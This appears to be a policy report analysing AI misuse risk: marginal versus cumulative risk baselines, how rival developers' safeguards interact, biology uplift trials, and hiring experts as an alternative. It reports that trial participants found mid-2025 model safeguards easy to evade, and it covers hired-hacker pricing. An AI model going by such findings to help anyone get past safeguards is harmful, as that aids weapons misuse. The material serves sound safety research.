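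Alaga and Chen warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model appear safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees some value in comparing a new model with existing ones, but warns that this could easily let risk grow exponentially. It describes judging each open-weight release against the previous one as a "slippery slope".

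The five releases could come from five companies, none of which has raised the total by more than 10%. A single company could also stay within the limit by splitting a 20% increase in successes between two releases that each raise them by about 9.5%.

Stating the limit in absolute terms doesn't solve the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases this way because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But a limit of 15 extra successes per release would also have allowed all five releases, since the largest increase is just under 15, though it would have stopped the sixth. To prevent unlimited accumulation, developers need to limit the total, or at least the increase over a fixed period.

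Small steps are also hard to detect. Imagine a trial with 100 people in each group, in which 20 would succeed with the previous model and 22 with the new one. Chance alone often produces a difference of two, so the result would probably not be statistically significant. If each new model raised the success rate by the same 10%, testers comparing the fifth model with the original baseline would expect about 32 successes against 20, and would have a roughly even chance of a significant result. Five trials could therefore each find "no significant uplift" over the previous model even if the success rate had risen by 61% in total.

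This argument only works if each release adds to what attackers can already do. If five companies release equally useful models, the first may raise attackers' success by 10% and the other four by nothing, so the total increase is still 10%.

### When either model is enough

Suppose two companies offer models A and B, which are equally capable and equally easy to get. In the 100-attacker example, an attack takes 100 hours with either one or 160 with the substitute, and each company can add a safeguard that takes at least 60 hours to evade. The number of successful attackers is then:

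| | B unrestricted | B safeguarded |
|---|---|---|
| A unrestricted | 50 | 50 |
| A safeguarded | 50 | 25 |

If only one company adds a safeguard, attackers use the other company's model and the safeguard prevents nothing. If both add one, the safeguards prevent 25 successful attacks, half the total. As long as neither has a safeguard, each company can truthfully report that adding one by itself would make no difference.

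The marginal risks of A and B don't add up to these 25 successes under either baseline. If each model is compared with a world that already has the other, each adds nothing, so the total is zero. If each is compared with a world that has neither model, each adds 25, so the total is 50.

One solution is to divide the credit equally, so that each safeguard gets 12.5. Economists reach the same answer with the Shapley value, which averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. The first company to add a safeguard prevents nothing and the second prevents 25, so each company averages 12.5 over the two possible orders.

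This is useful for deciding whether both companies should act, but it doesn't predict what one would achieve by acting alone, which is still nothing. If each safeguard blocks legitimate work worth as much as preventing ten successful attacks, the two together prevent 25 attacks and block work worth 20, so they are worth having. They stop being worth having if each blocks work worth more than preventing 12.5 attacks.

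Partial safeguards have the same problem. Suppose A's safeguard takes 20 hours to evade and B's takes 60. Attackers choose A, and 40 succeed. B's developer could then weaken its safeguard to 20 hours without causing any more successes, but A's developer would lose its reason to improve. Raising A's safeguard to 60 hours would prevent 15 successes if B's stayed at 60, and none if B's had fallen to 20. Some company policies allow a developer to relax its safeguards after a rival's release, and a check of only the immediate effect on risk would not account for the rival's lost reason to improve.

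Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, but some courts abandon it when several parties contributed, and would hold every owner liable. Meta's 2025 framework used a test similar to "but for", under which a model reached its critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. If A and B could each make the same attack possible, neither would reach the threshold.

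In practice, two models are rarely perfect replacements for each other. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could match a rival's weaker safeguards without increasing the total risk of misuse only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. If only 40% of the attackers in the example knew about B, a strong safeguard on A alone would prevent 15 successes instead of none. A developer that claims its safeguard would achieve nothing therefore needs evidence about the attackers as well as the rival model.

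### Does marginal risk excuse every developer?

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether, because it allows each developer to excuse itself by pointing to the others. Suppose 50 attackers succeed using model A or model B. Each model's developer can say that the attackers would otherwise have used the other model. People don't usually accept "everyone else is doing it" as a reason to endanger others. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

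*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what would happen if companies included their competitors' expected models in their risk estimates. Each company might then act recklessly partly because it expected the others to, even if none had yet released anything dangerous.

A developer's excuse that its own model adds little risk is stronger when the risks from different developers overlap more. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 3%, and removing one developer cuts it by a third, so none of them can call its contribution negligible. If each has a 70% chance, the total is 97%, and removing one developer only cuts it to 91%. The excuse therefore gets stronger as the total risk rises, which is a serious defect in a safety standard. Misuse can be an extreme case of overlap, since an attacker who is refused by one model can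 deliberately look for another.

Defenders of marginal reasoning reply that a developer can consider the total risk unacceptable and still believe that withdrawing would increase it. Anthropic argues in its current policy that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be a good reason to stay in the industry, but it doesn't show that any particular safeguard is useless, so a company could accept the argument and still keep its biology filter.

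The reason developers fail to act also matters. In the earlier example, each safeguard costs as much as the harm from ten successful attacks. If both developers weigh public harm equally with their own costs, neither wants to go first, because a safeguard at only one developer prevents no attacks. But once both have safeguards, neither wants to remove its own, because the savings would equal the harm from ten attacks while 25 more would succeed. They mainly need confidence in each other, which public commitments and outside testing might provide.

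Now suppose each developer gives harm to the public only a fifth of the weight it gives its own costs. The 25 additional successes count as five, so removing the safeguard is worthwhile for a developer even if the other keeps its safeguard. A promise would then be hard to trust, and the developers would need an enforceable rule. Marginal risk is the same in both cases, so a government can't use a developer's estimate of it to determine whether voluntary coordination will work.

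### Reporting both

Since the two baselines answer different questions, developers can report both. Anthropic's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess both overall and marginal risk, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). This allows Anthropic to state that the industry's total risk is too high even when it decides to proceed. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcome the change but note that the reports still rely largely on the company's assessment of itself.

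A single developer choosing a safeguard should use the post-AI figure, because it can't control what other developers offer. In the example with two unrestricted models, a safeguard on A alone would prevent nothing by that figure, so A's developer has a reason to seek an agreement with B's developer before accepting a safeguard with large drawbacks. A's developer should also repeat the estimate whenever B changes, because a safeguard on A would prevent 25 successes once B had one too.

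A government writing a rule for all developers needs to know what would happen if they all complied, so the relevant figure is the one for A compared with a world that has neither model, which is 25 successes. Adding up the companies' post-AI figures would give zero and suggest that no rule was needed.

Governments should still be careful with a pre-AI figure, because no rule can restore the conditions of 2023. Suppose the first three of the five releases in the earlier table were open-weight models that attackers had already downloaded. A rule that made the last two models completely unusable for attacks would still leave about 133 successes a year, preventing 28 of the 61 additional successes. Preventing the other 33 would require defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as DNA screening.

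Such defences take time to build, so the combined risk has to be tracked before it becomes alarming. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors behind their risk estimates, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also asks developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate release threshold. A company can do much of this for its own models, but no single company can assess the combined risk from every developer's models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists measuring risk across the industry as an unsolved problem, and assigns it to standards bodies, intergovernmental bodies and outside evaluators as well as developers.

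## What have biology trials found, and what did their control groups have?

A biology trial's baseline depends on what its control group is allowed to use. In most trials so far, the control group has had roughly a search engine and no AI. These trials compare the model with a world without modern AI, and the search engine stands in for the attacker's next-best alternative. Their results still range from no measurable benefit to a fourfold gain in accuracy, so most of that range must come from other differences, such as the tasks and the models.

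### How an uplift trial works

Organisers choose a type of attacker to study, usually a novice, and recruit people with similar skills. They set a safe task that stands in for part of planning or making a weapon, then randomly assign participants to use the model or join the control arm. If participants chose for themselves, more able or motivated people might pick the model, and their success would look like the model's effect. Graders score the work by rules fixed in advance, ideally without knowing which arm it came from.

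The effect size is the gap between the arms, which researchers report as a difference or a ratio. A fourfold rise could be from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%, so a developer needs the difference as well as the ratio.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects a real effect of a given size. It rises with the number of participants, and it is low when almost nobody succeeds in either group. A low-powered trial that finds no significant difference is weak evidence that the model doesn't help.

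### The first studies

In 2023, Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots and obtained information that could help someone do harm. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the exercise had no control arm. It therefore couldn't show how much the students would have found with a search engine.

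The research organisation RAND added a control arm in a 2024 study. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone (the control arm) or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The two arms' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time).

OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 compared people who had only the internet with people who also had the model. The participants were 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on average for accuracy and completeness, but by less than one point out of ten, and the gains weren't statistically significant.

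### Eight weeks in a laboratory

These early participants only had to write things down. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices do physical work in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted five tasks that together stood in for making a virus, using harmless materials. The organisers told them what to produce but not how, and trained them only in safety and in using language models. Participants had to pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

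The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and read discussion forums but not post in them. The organisers blocked email, messaging and every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the other arm had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The control arm therefore shows what a novice can do alone with a good laboratory and the internet but no AI tools.

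The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which five of the 76 controls (6.6%) and four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) achieved. The 95% confidence intervals are about 3% to 14% for the controls and 2% to 13% for the model arm, using Hong and colleagues' method for each arm. The model arm's success rate was 0.79 times the controls' rate, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models having cut completion by three quarters or having more than doubled it.

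Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why so few people completed all three tasks. The chance of doing so is the product of the chances of completing each, so someone with a 50% chance at each of three independent tasks would complete all three one time in eight. With completion this rare, two more successes in the model arm would have put it ahead.

The organisers planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rate in the control arm was about 7%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of producing a significant result if a model doubled the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%.

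In one task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of controls, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but limiting the comparison to them loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The model arm also succeeded about six days earlier.

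Hong and colleagues then split the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that more people completed the step with AI models than without them in 21 cases. A statistical model that pooled the tasks after the trial estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation for these results, but the trial can't establish its size.

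The control arm's results directly estimate an attacker's alternative. More than half of the controls used websites and videos to learn to grow human cells, a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. The ability of novices without AI had been a major point of disagreement, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its account comes from one of the trial's senior authors. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had expected 12% of controls and 27% of people with models to complete the core tasks. METR says several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the results.

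### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the small benefit was that a chatbot can't easily convey tacit knowledge in text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations with the models. The analysis was a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

They looked closely at a step that needs no manual skill, in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a supplied set and decided how to join them. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed in the laboratory, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle.

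But many of those 56 people had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and that four others chose the right pieces but an unsuitable method. That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded. Since 12 of them did, the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and answer badly written questions much better. This weakens the case that manual skill alone held the novices back, though it doesn't settle the wider dispute over tacit knowledge.

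It also doesn't show how many more novices would finish with a 2026 model. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest. If so, the others would have succeeded less often even with perfect advice. Better answers to one planning question are a reason to expect more uplift, but only another laboratory trial could measure the increase.

An earlier and much smaller laboratory trial also found hints of a benefit. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task, which was to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein. None of the ten had experience of this kind of work. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and the other five had the internet but no AI.

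Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five controls. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 had succeeded. The paper reports three successes among the controls, but it also reports one on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

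The pilot's controls, unlike Active Site's, got brief help from a specialist when they were stuck, as did participants in the model arm. Giving the controls occasional expert help as well as the internet would tend to shrink any advantage from the model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should study where people get stuck rather than rely on statistical significance, because such trials will usually be too small. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, so that any uplift is visible. But Active Site's trial shows that if a task is so hard that few people complete it even with a model, a trial of 153 people can miss a large effect.

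### Written questions and attack plans

Novices have gained much more from models on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The controls could use the web and other information sources, but had to search in a view that leaves out AI summaries.

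On three of the four test sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, so this doesn't show that the novices had reached an expert's general level of ability.

In the trial, ten people without a scientific or technical background answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer programming task each, with or without models. Comparing each of the ten people's results with and without models controls for differences in ability, but ten people are a narrow sample of possible attackers. Some participants had evaluated language models before and might have used them better than a typical novice.

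Unlike Active Site, Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, so the safeguards of mid-2025 apparently took little effort to evade for test questions of this kind. The finding doesn't show how the same safeguards would have handled open requests for help with a weapon.

Amazon researchers and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a far larger trial of attack planning, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. They report 527 teams, but the group sizes they list add up to 531. Of these, 139 teams worked on biology, and their members had taken at least one relevant college course but hadn't finished a degree in the field. They planned an attack for an imagined lone attacker with $7,500, and specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

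The trial had three groups:

- The control-only group planned for one day with a search engine and no model.
- The treatment-only group planned for one day with a pre-release model.
- The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day, then used the model on the second day to revise the same plans.

The third group let the researchers distinguish help with writing a plan from help with improving one. This matters for safeguards because an attacker may turn to a model only after getting stuck. But no group spent a second day revising without the model, so any improvement in the crossover group could have come partly from the extra day.

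Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model gave statistically significant gains in both writing and revising plans on the same measure, and each gain was at least a tenth of the rating scale. Biology didn't meet this test, and of the four weapon types, only radiological weapons did. After Amazon added safeguards for the radiological risks, the researchers repeated the test and the model no longer met it.

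The biology result is more informative than RAND's because the trial was much larger. However, a model could fail such a strict test and still provide some help. Instructions can read like an expert's without making an attack likely to work. Specialists rated 19% of the model-assisted biology work as expert-level instruction, but their lowest average estimate of the assisted plans' chance of causing mass casualties was 2.6%.

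### Anthropic's trials and their missing controls

Anthropic has explained its choice of control group more directly than most developers, arguing in 2025 that a test of usefulness should compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative—in this case, the internet". However, an attacker may go to some trouble to get a more useful tool than the most accessible one.

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the controls.

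In both that trial and Amazon's, participants wrote attack plans and the controls had internet access, but the conclusions about biology differed. The trials used different models and scoring methods. A plan that covers more steps can score higher on a checklist and still be unlikely to succeed because one essential step is wrong. Anthropic's groups were also so small that one or two unusually able people could have changed the ratio noticeably.

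Anthropic's April 2026 system card, the safety document published with a model, describes a trial of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a detailed laboratory plan, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. Twelve people had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten had the older Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

Plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors and were significantly better than the controls' plans. Nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best had two critical errors. Plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Such differences make it risky to compare models tested in separate trials, especially when each arm has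 about ten people.

The same system card describes a second trial, in which ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, but mentions no control arm. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes five teams that attempted a similar exercise, and it also mentions no control arm. In the chemistry trial for Mythos 5, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet.

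In another exercise for Mythos 5, Anthropic compared biologists who specialised in the subject with biologists who didn't. Each biologist worked with someone skilled at using language models, and every team had Mythos 5. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored all three specialist teams. This suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, which the internet-only trials don't test. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart the two groups would have been without it.

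When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, whose system card appeared in September 2026, the specialists came out slightly ahead. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have completed the task without the model. They were guessing how they would have done with their next-best alternative, which a control arm would have measured.

Active Site's trial gives reason to distrust such guesses. During the trial, the control group became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while participants who had models came to find the models less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

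The September system card describes no biology trial with an internet-only arm. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its risk assessment. It already treats its most capable models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies safeguards to those models accordingly. This approach is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence about how much the safeguards achieve.

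### Why the results differ

| Trial | What the control arm could use | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Internet | 15 teams in total | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet | 100 people in total | Small gains, not significant |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Internet without AI, brief expert help | 5 with model, 5 without | 3 successes against 1 on first attempt |
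| Claude Opus 4 planning, 2025 | Basic internet | Groups of 8 to 10 | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| Eight-week laboratory trial, 2026 | Web without AI, no contact with others | 77 with models, 76 without | 5.2% against 6.6% completed core tasks |
| Eight written test sets, 2026 | Web search without AI | 57 people in total | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Mythos Preview laboratory plans, 2026 | Internet | 12 with model, 6 without | Significantly better plans, none complete |
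| Amazon attack plans (biology only), 2026 | Search engine | 49 began with model, 90 without | No material uplift |

The type of task explains much of the gap between Active Site's laboratory trial and the written tests. Participants in both used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Novices using these models answered written questions about four times as accurately but were no more likely to finish the core laboratory work.

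Physical skill is only part of the reason. A written test question already includes the relevant details. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out which details matter, and recognise a bad answer before spending several days acting on it. Participants made the wrong choices that Rodriguez and colleagues found on paper, but during a long project where nobody had written the questions for them.

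RAND tested models from summer 2023, and most of the larger trials used models from mid-2025. A null result from either period is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. However, small trials don't always detect progress, as the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results show.

Participants also don't get everything they could from a model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them. In Anthropic's trial, Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than biologists with doctorates who had its help. In the eight-week trial, 40% of people with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model work out what went wrong.

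A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, or have better software built around it. METR therefore warns that laboratory trials may underestimate how much models can help people in the real world. But Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at growing cells, so using a model more may not be enough.

Low statistical power explains some of the apparent disagreement between these trials. The eight-week trial can't rule out that models more than doubled completion, and the 2.53-fold gain for Claude Opus 4 comes from very small groups. A moderate benefit would be consistent with both results.

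### What the internet-only control leaves out

The internet-only arm excludes AI, which almost any real attacker would have. By mid-2025, search engines often showed AI answers above their results, and Active Site's organisers had to block those answers to keep AI out of the control arm. In both arms, they also blocked models from every company except the three they had chosen. An attacker blocked by safeguards could try any of those other models, including open-weight ones.

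Control groups usually couldn't consult other people either. Active Site's controls couldn't ask a question on a forum, write to a scientist or pay for advice. This restriction was reasonable, since the organisers wanted to know what a novice could do alone, and an attacker who asks around also risks exposure. But for someone with money or contacts, the next-best alternative to a model may be a person. The Los Alamos pilot gave both its control and model arms the same expert help, limited to brief interventions. None of these trials gave the control arm a paid expert as a substitute for the model.

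Other features of the trials made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, paid the participants, and split the work into separate tasks. Both arms had these advantages, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the control arm's 6.6% isn't the chance that a lone novice would succeed at home, so multiplying it by a number of attackers would give a misleading estimate of risk.

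The missing tools affect positive and negative results differently. If an unrestricted model really gives no advantage over the web, it also gives none over something better than the web, so a safeguard on it would prevent little whichever baseline the developer prefers. If the model does beat the web, its advantage might shrink or disappear against a rival model, so measuring what a safeguard prevents also requires a comparison with that rival.

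In the earlier notation, the two arms estimate p_none(t) and p_pre(t), but the most that a safeguard can prevent depends on p_pre(t) and p_alt(t). An attacker's best route that avoids the guarded model is at least as good as the web, because the attacker can still use the web. A trial with an internet-only control group therefore gives an upper limit on what one developer's safeguard can prevent, provided that participants use the model as well as an attacker would. If they use it less well, the estimated limit could be too low.

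Suppose 20% of novices succeed using only the web, 27% with the best open-weight model, and 30% with a new model that has no safeguards. A trial whose control group had only the web would measure an uplift of ten percentage points. But a perfect safeguard on the new model would lower the success rate by only three points if every blocked attacker could use the open-weight model.

Measuring the smaller gap would be much harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% with the usual statistical test, a trial needs about 290 people in each arm. For a rise from 27% to 30%, it needs more than 3,500 in each arm. Active Site's trial had 153 participants, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR notes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model for people already recruited is easy. That makes a third arm affordable, but the trial would still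 need thousands more participants to detect the smaller gap.

Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring time, errors or completed steps instead of final success, as several of these trials did. The Mythos Preview trial has part of the right design because one arm used Opus 4.6. For an attacker who already has a model like Opus 4.6, the fall from 6.6 critical errors with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview is a better measure of the added help than the internet-only comparison. But Opus 4.6 has its own safeguards, so it fairly represents the attacker's alternative only if the attacker can evade them or find an equally capable open-weight model.

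### Which safeguard question a trial can answer

An internet-only trial can help determine whether a type of model needs safeguards at all. It estimates how much less a certain kind of person would achieve at a certain task if no AI help were available. This is close to what a government needs to know when considering a rule for every developer.

The trial can't show what one developer would prevent by strengthening its own filter. A trial that could would give both arms the new model, with safeguards on in one arm and off in the other, and every other tool a real attacker could get, including rival models and perhaps a budget for expert advice. Participants would decide for themselves whether to work around the safeguards or use something else, so the difference in success between the arms would measure what the safeguards prevent. None of the trials in the table has this design. To run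 one, organisers would have to let participants try to evade safeguards on dangerous subjects, under close supervision.

Even a trial like that would leave out would-be attackers whom a safeguard might discourage from starting, because its volunteers are paid to attend. Trials of novices also provide little evidence about trained teams, who have different alternatives and can judge a model's answers better. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

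Timing limits all of these trials. The companies released four new frontier models while Active Site's trial was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use before each release. It also advises companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows they're needed. If a trial finds more uplift than expected from a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before release.

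## Can an attacker hire the expertise instead?

An attacker with money could try to hire someone who already has the skills, which the trials' control groups couldn't do. A good expert may be more useful than any model, because they can do the difficult parts themselves, work beside the attacker in the laboratory, and spot mistakes the attacker would miss. But the attacker first has to find an expert, persuade and pay them, and trust them to keep quiet.

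### What an expert really costs

In the worked example, an attack took 100 hours with an unrestricted model and 400 hours without AI. Suppose it takes only 80 hours with an expert's help. If skill were all that mattered, a safeguard on the model would seem to prevent nothing, because the attacker could work faster with the expert.

Now suppose the attacker needs 60 hours to find and vet the expert, who charges $2,000. If the attacker values an hour at $25, the fee is equivalent to another 80 hours. Hiring the expert is then equivalent to 220 hours of work in total, and strengthening the model's safeguard remains worthwhile until evading it takes 120 hours. If the attacker would also work 180 hours to avoid the risk that the expert goes to the police, the total reaches 400 hours, and hiring is no better than working without AI.

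The risk of being reported grows with every person the attacker approaches. Suppose one expert in 100 would accept the job, ten would report it, and the other 89 would refuse and say nothing. An attacker who keeps asking until someone accepts or reports the offer has a one in 11 chance of hiring someone before being reported. If only two in 100 would report it, the chance rises to one in three. The person who accepts may still change their mind or turn out to be an undercover officer.

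An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the risk that a hired expert would report them. When a model runs on a developer's servers, monitoring removes that advantage, even if it doesn't stop the model from answering.

Experts are also scarce, and each can work with only a few clients, whereas a developer can serve a model to thousands of people at once. Suppose hiring an expert takes 160 hours in total, the same as the substitute in the worked example, but there are only enough willing experts for five attackers. With a very strong safeguard on the model, 25 attackers are persistent enough to hire an expert, but only five of them can. If those five are chosen at random, about four of the five most persistent attackers don't get an expert but succeed without one, and without AI. About nine attacks succeed in total, so the safeguard prevents about 41 of the original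 50. It would prevent only 25 if every attacker could hire an expert.

### Prices and reliability of hired hackers

Hired hackers are one of the few kinds of illicit expert whose prices researchers have measured. In *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues (2019) posed as buyers and asked 27 services to break into Gmail accounts. The researchers had invented the account holders and given them websites, contacts and old emails.

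Ten services never replied, nine refused the work, and three appeared to be scams. Only five made a real attempt. The researchers gave them 11 jobs in total. Four led to full access to the account, at prices from $307 to $460. A fifth produced only a password, for about $100. The seller took a further payment to get past the account's second login check, then stopped replying.

At $25 an hour, $460 equals about 18 hours of the attacker's time. But only three of the 27 services could log in to an account, so a buyer who tried them in random order would, on average, reach a working one on the seventh attempt. The attacks involved about ten emails over one to 25 days. A model that could do the same job would be available immediately, and the attacker could test it before relying on it.

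The results overstate how well these services work against real people, because the researchers deliberately clicked on the attackers' links and typed in the login codes. Google examined the three successful services' attempts on real accounts and found that the services supplied a valid code for only 34% of the accounts that required one sent by text message.

Mirian and colleagues also found that Google linked 372 targeted accounts to the three services over seven months in 2018, or about 13 a week. This is a minimum, since Google couldn't count people who ignored the emails. Even so, someone who wanted to break into 10,000 accounts probably couldn't have hired enough help. It would also have cost $3.8 million at $383 an account, the price of two of the successful jobs. A hired hacker may therefore substitute well for a model in an attack on one person but poorly in an attack on thousands.

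These prices are eight years old and cover one fairly simple service. Mirian and colleagues found their sellers through forums, search engines and companies' abuse teams, and may have missed better ones. TechRepublic's *The business of hackers-for-hire threat actors* reports that some firms sell only to a limited group of clients and some use private investigators as go-betweens. A client with the right contacts might get more reliable help than the researchers did, but a newcomer would struggle to reach those sellers.

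Better account security also made hackers more expensive. Sellers charged more when they learned that an account had a second login check, and one service's advertised price for hacking a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018. Mirian and colleagues suggest that stronger protections and a shrinking market both contributed. When defences raise the price of hiring a hacker, a safeguard on a model can prevent more harm.

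### Thresholds based on replacing experts

Some safety policies compare models with hired experts directly. One threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers new chemical or biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon when doing so would otherwise require "recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

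The policy's footnotes give examples of these terms. The small number might be hundreds, and the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international programmes. "Otherwise" might mean the world of 2023 models described earlier.

Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely such a team is to recruit the specialist, although this largely determines how much the model adds. If the world had 300 suitable specialists and one in 100 would accept the job, the team would have to find those three without alerting the rest. A model that did the same work would then be worth far more to the team than a specialist's salary. The same model might add little for a state that already employs such a specialist.

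The comparison also affects how strong the safeguard should be. A novice might give up after a few dozen hours of failing to evade it, but a team that would otherwise spend a year looking for a specialist has good reason to keep trying for months. Anthropic therefore recommends that, past this threshold, developers make their models difficult to misuse even for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers.

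A developer could test for the threshold directly by giving one team of recent PhDs the new model and giving a similar team a leading specialist and a 2023 model. Anthropic's trials of specialists and non-specialists don't make this comparison, because both groups had the new model. The direct test would be expensive because it would need several teams of each kind, and leading specialists are rare.

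A threshold can also take price into account. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. Its cyber threshold covers a model that can carry out attacks by itself with the sophistication and scale typical of a state's operations, at about the cost of hiring human experts, or less. METR says the draft doesn't represent its view of an ideal policy.

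Price matters because a cheap model could make sophisticated attacks far more common. But a test based only on price leaves out delay, secrecy and supply. Suppose an operation needs ten experts for three months at $15,000 each per month, or $450,000. A model that did the same work for $700,000 would probably fall below that test's threshold. A criminal group that couldn't recruit ten experts at any price might still pay for it, while a state with its own experts would have little reason to.

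Under Anthropic's policy, models can meet the threshold for automated AI research by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The policy sets no such cost limit for weapons specialists, which seems sensible because a team with millions of dollars is more likely to be held back by a shortage of willing specialists than by their fees.

### What recruited scientists achieved

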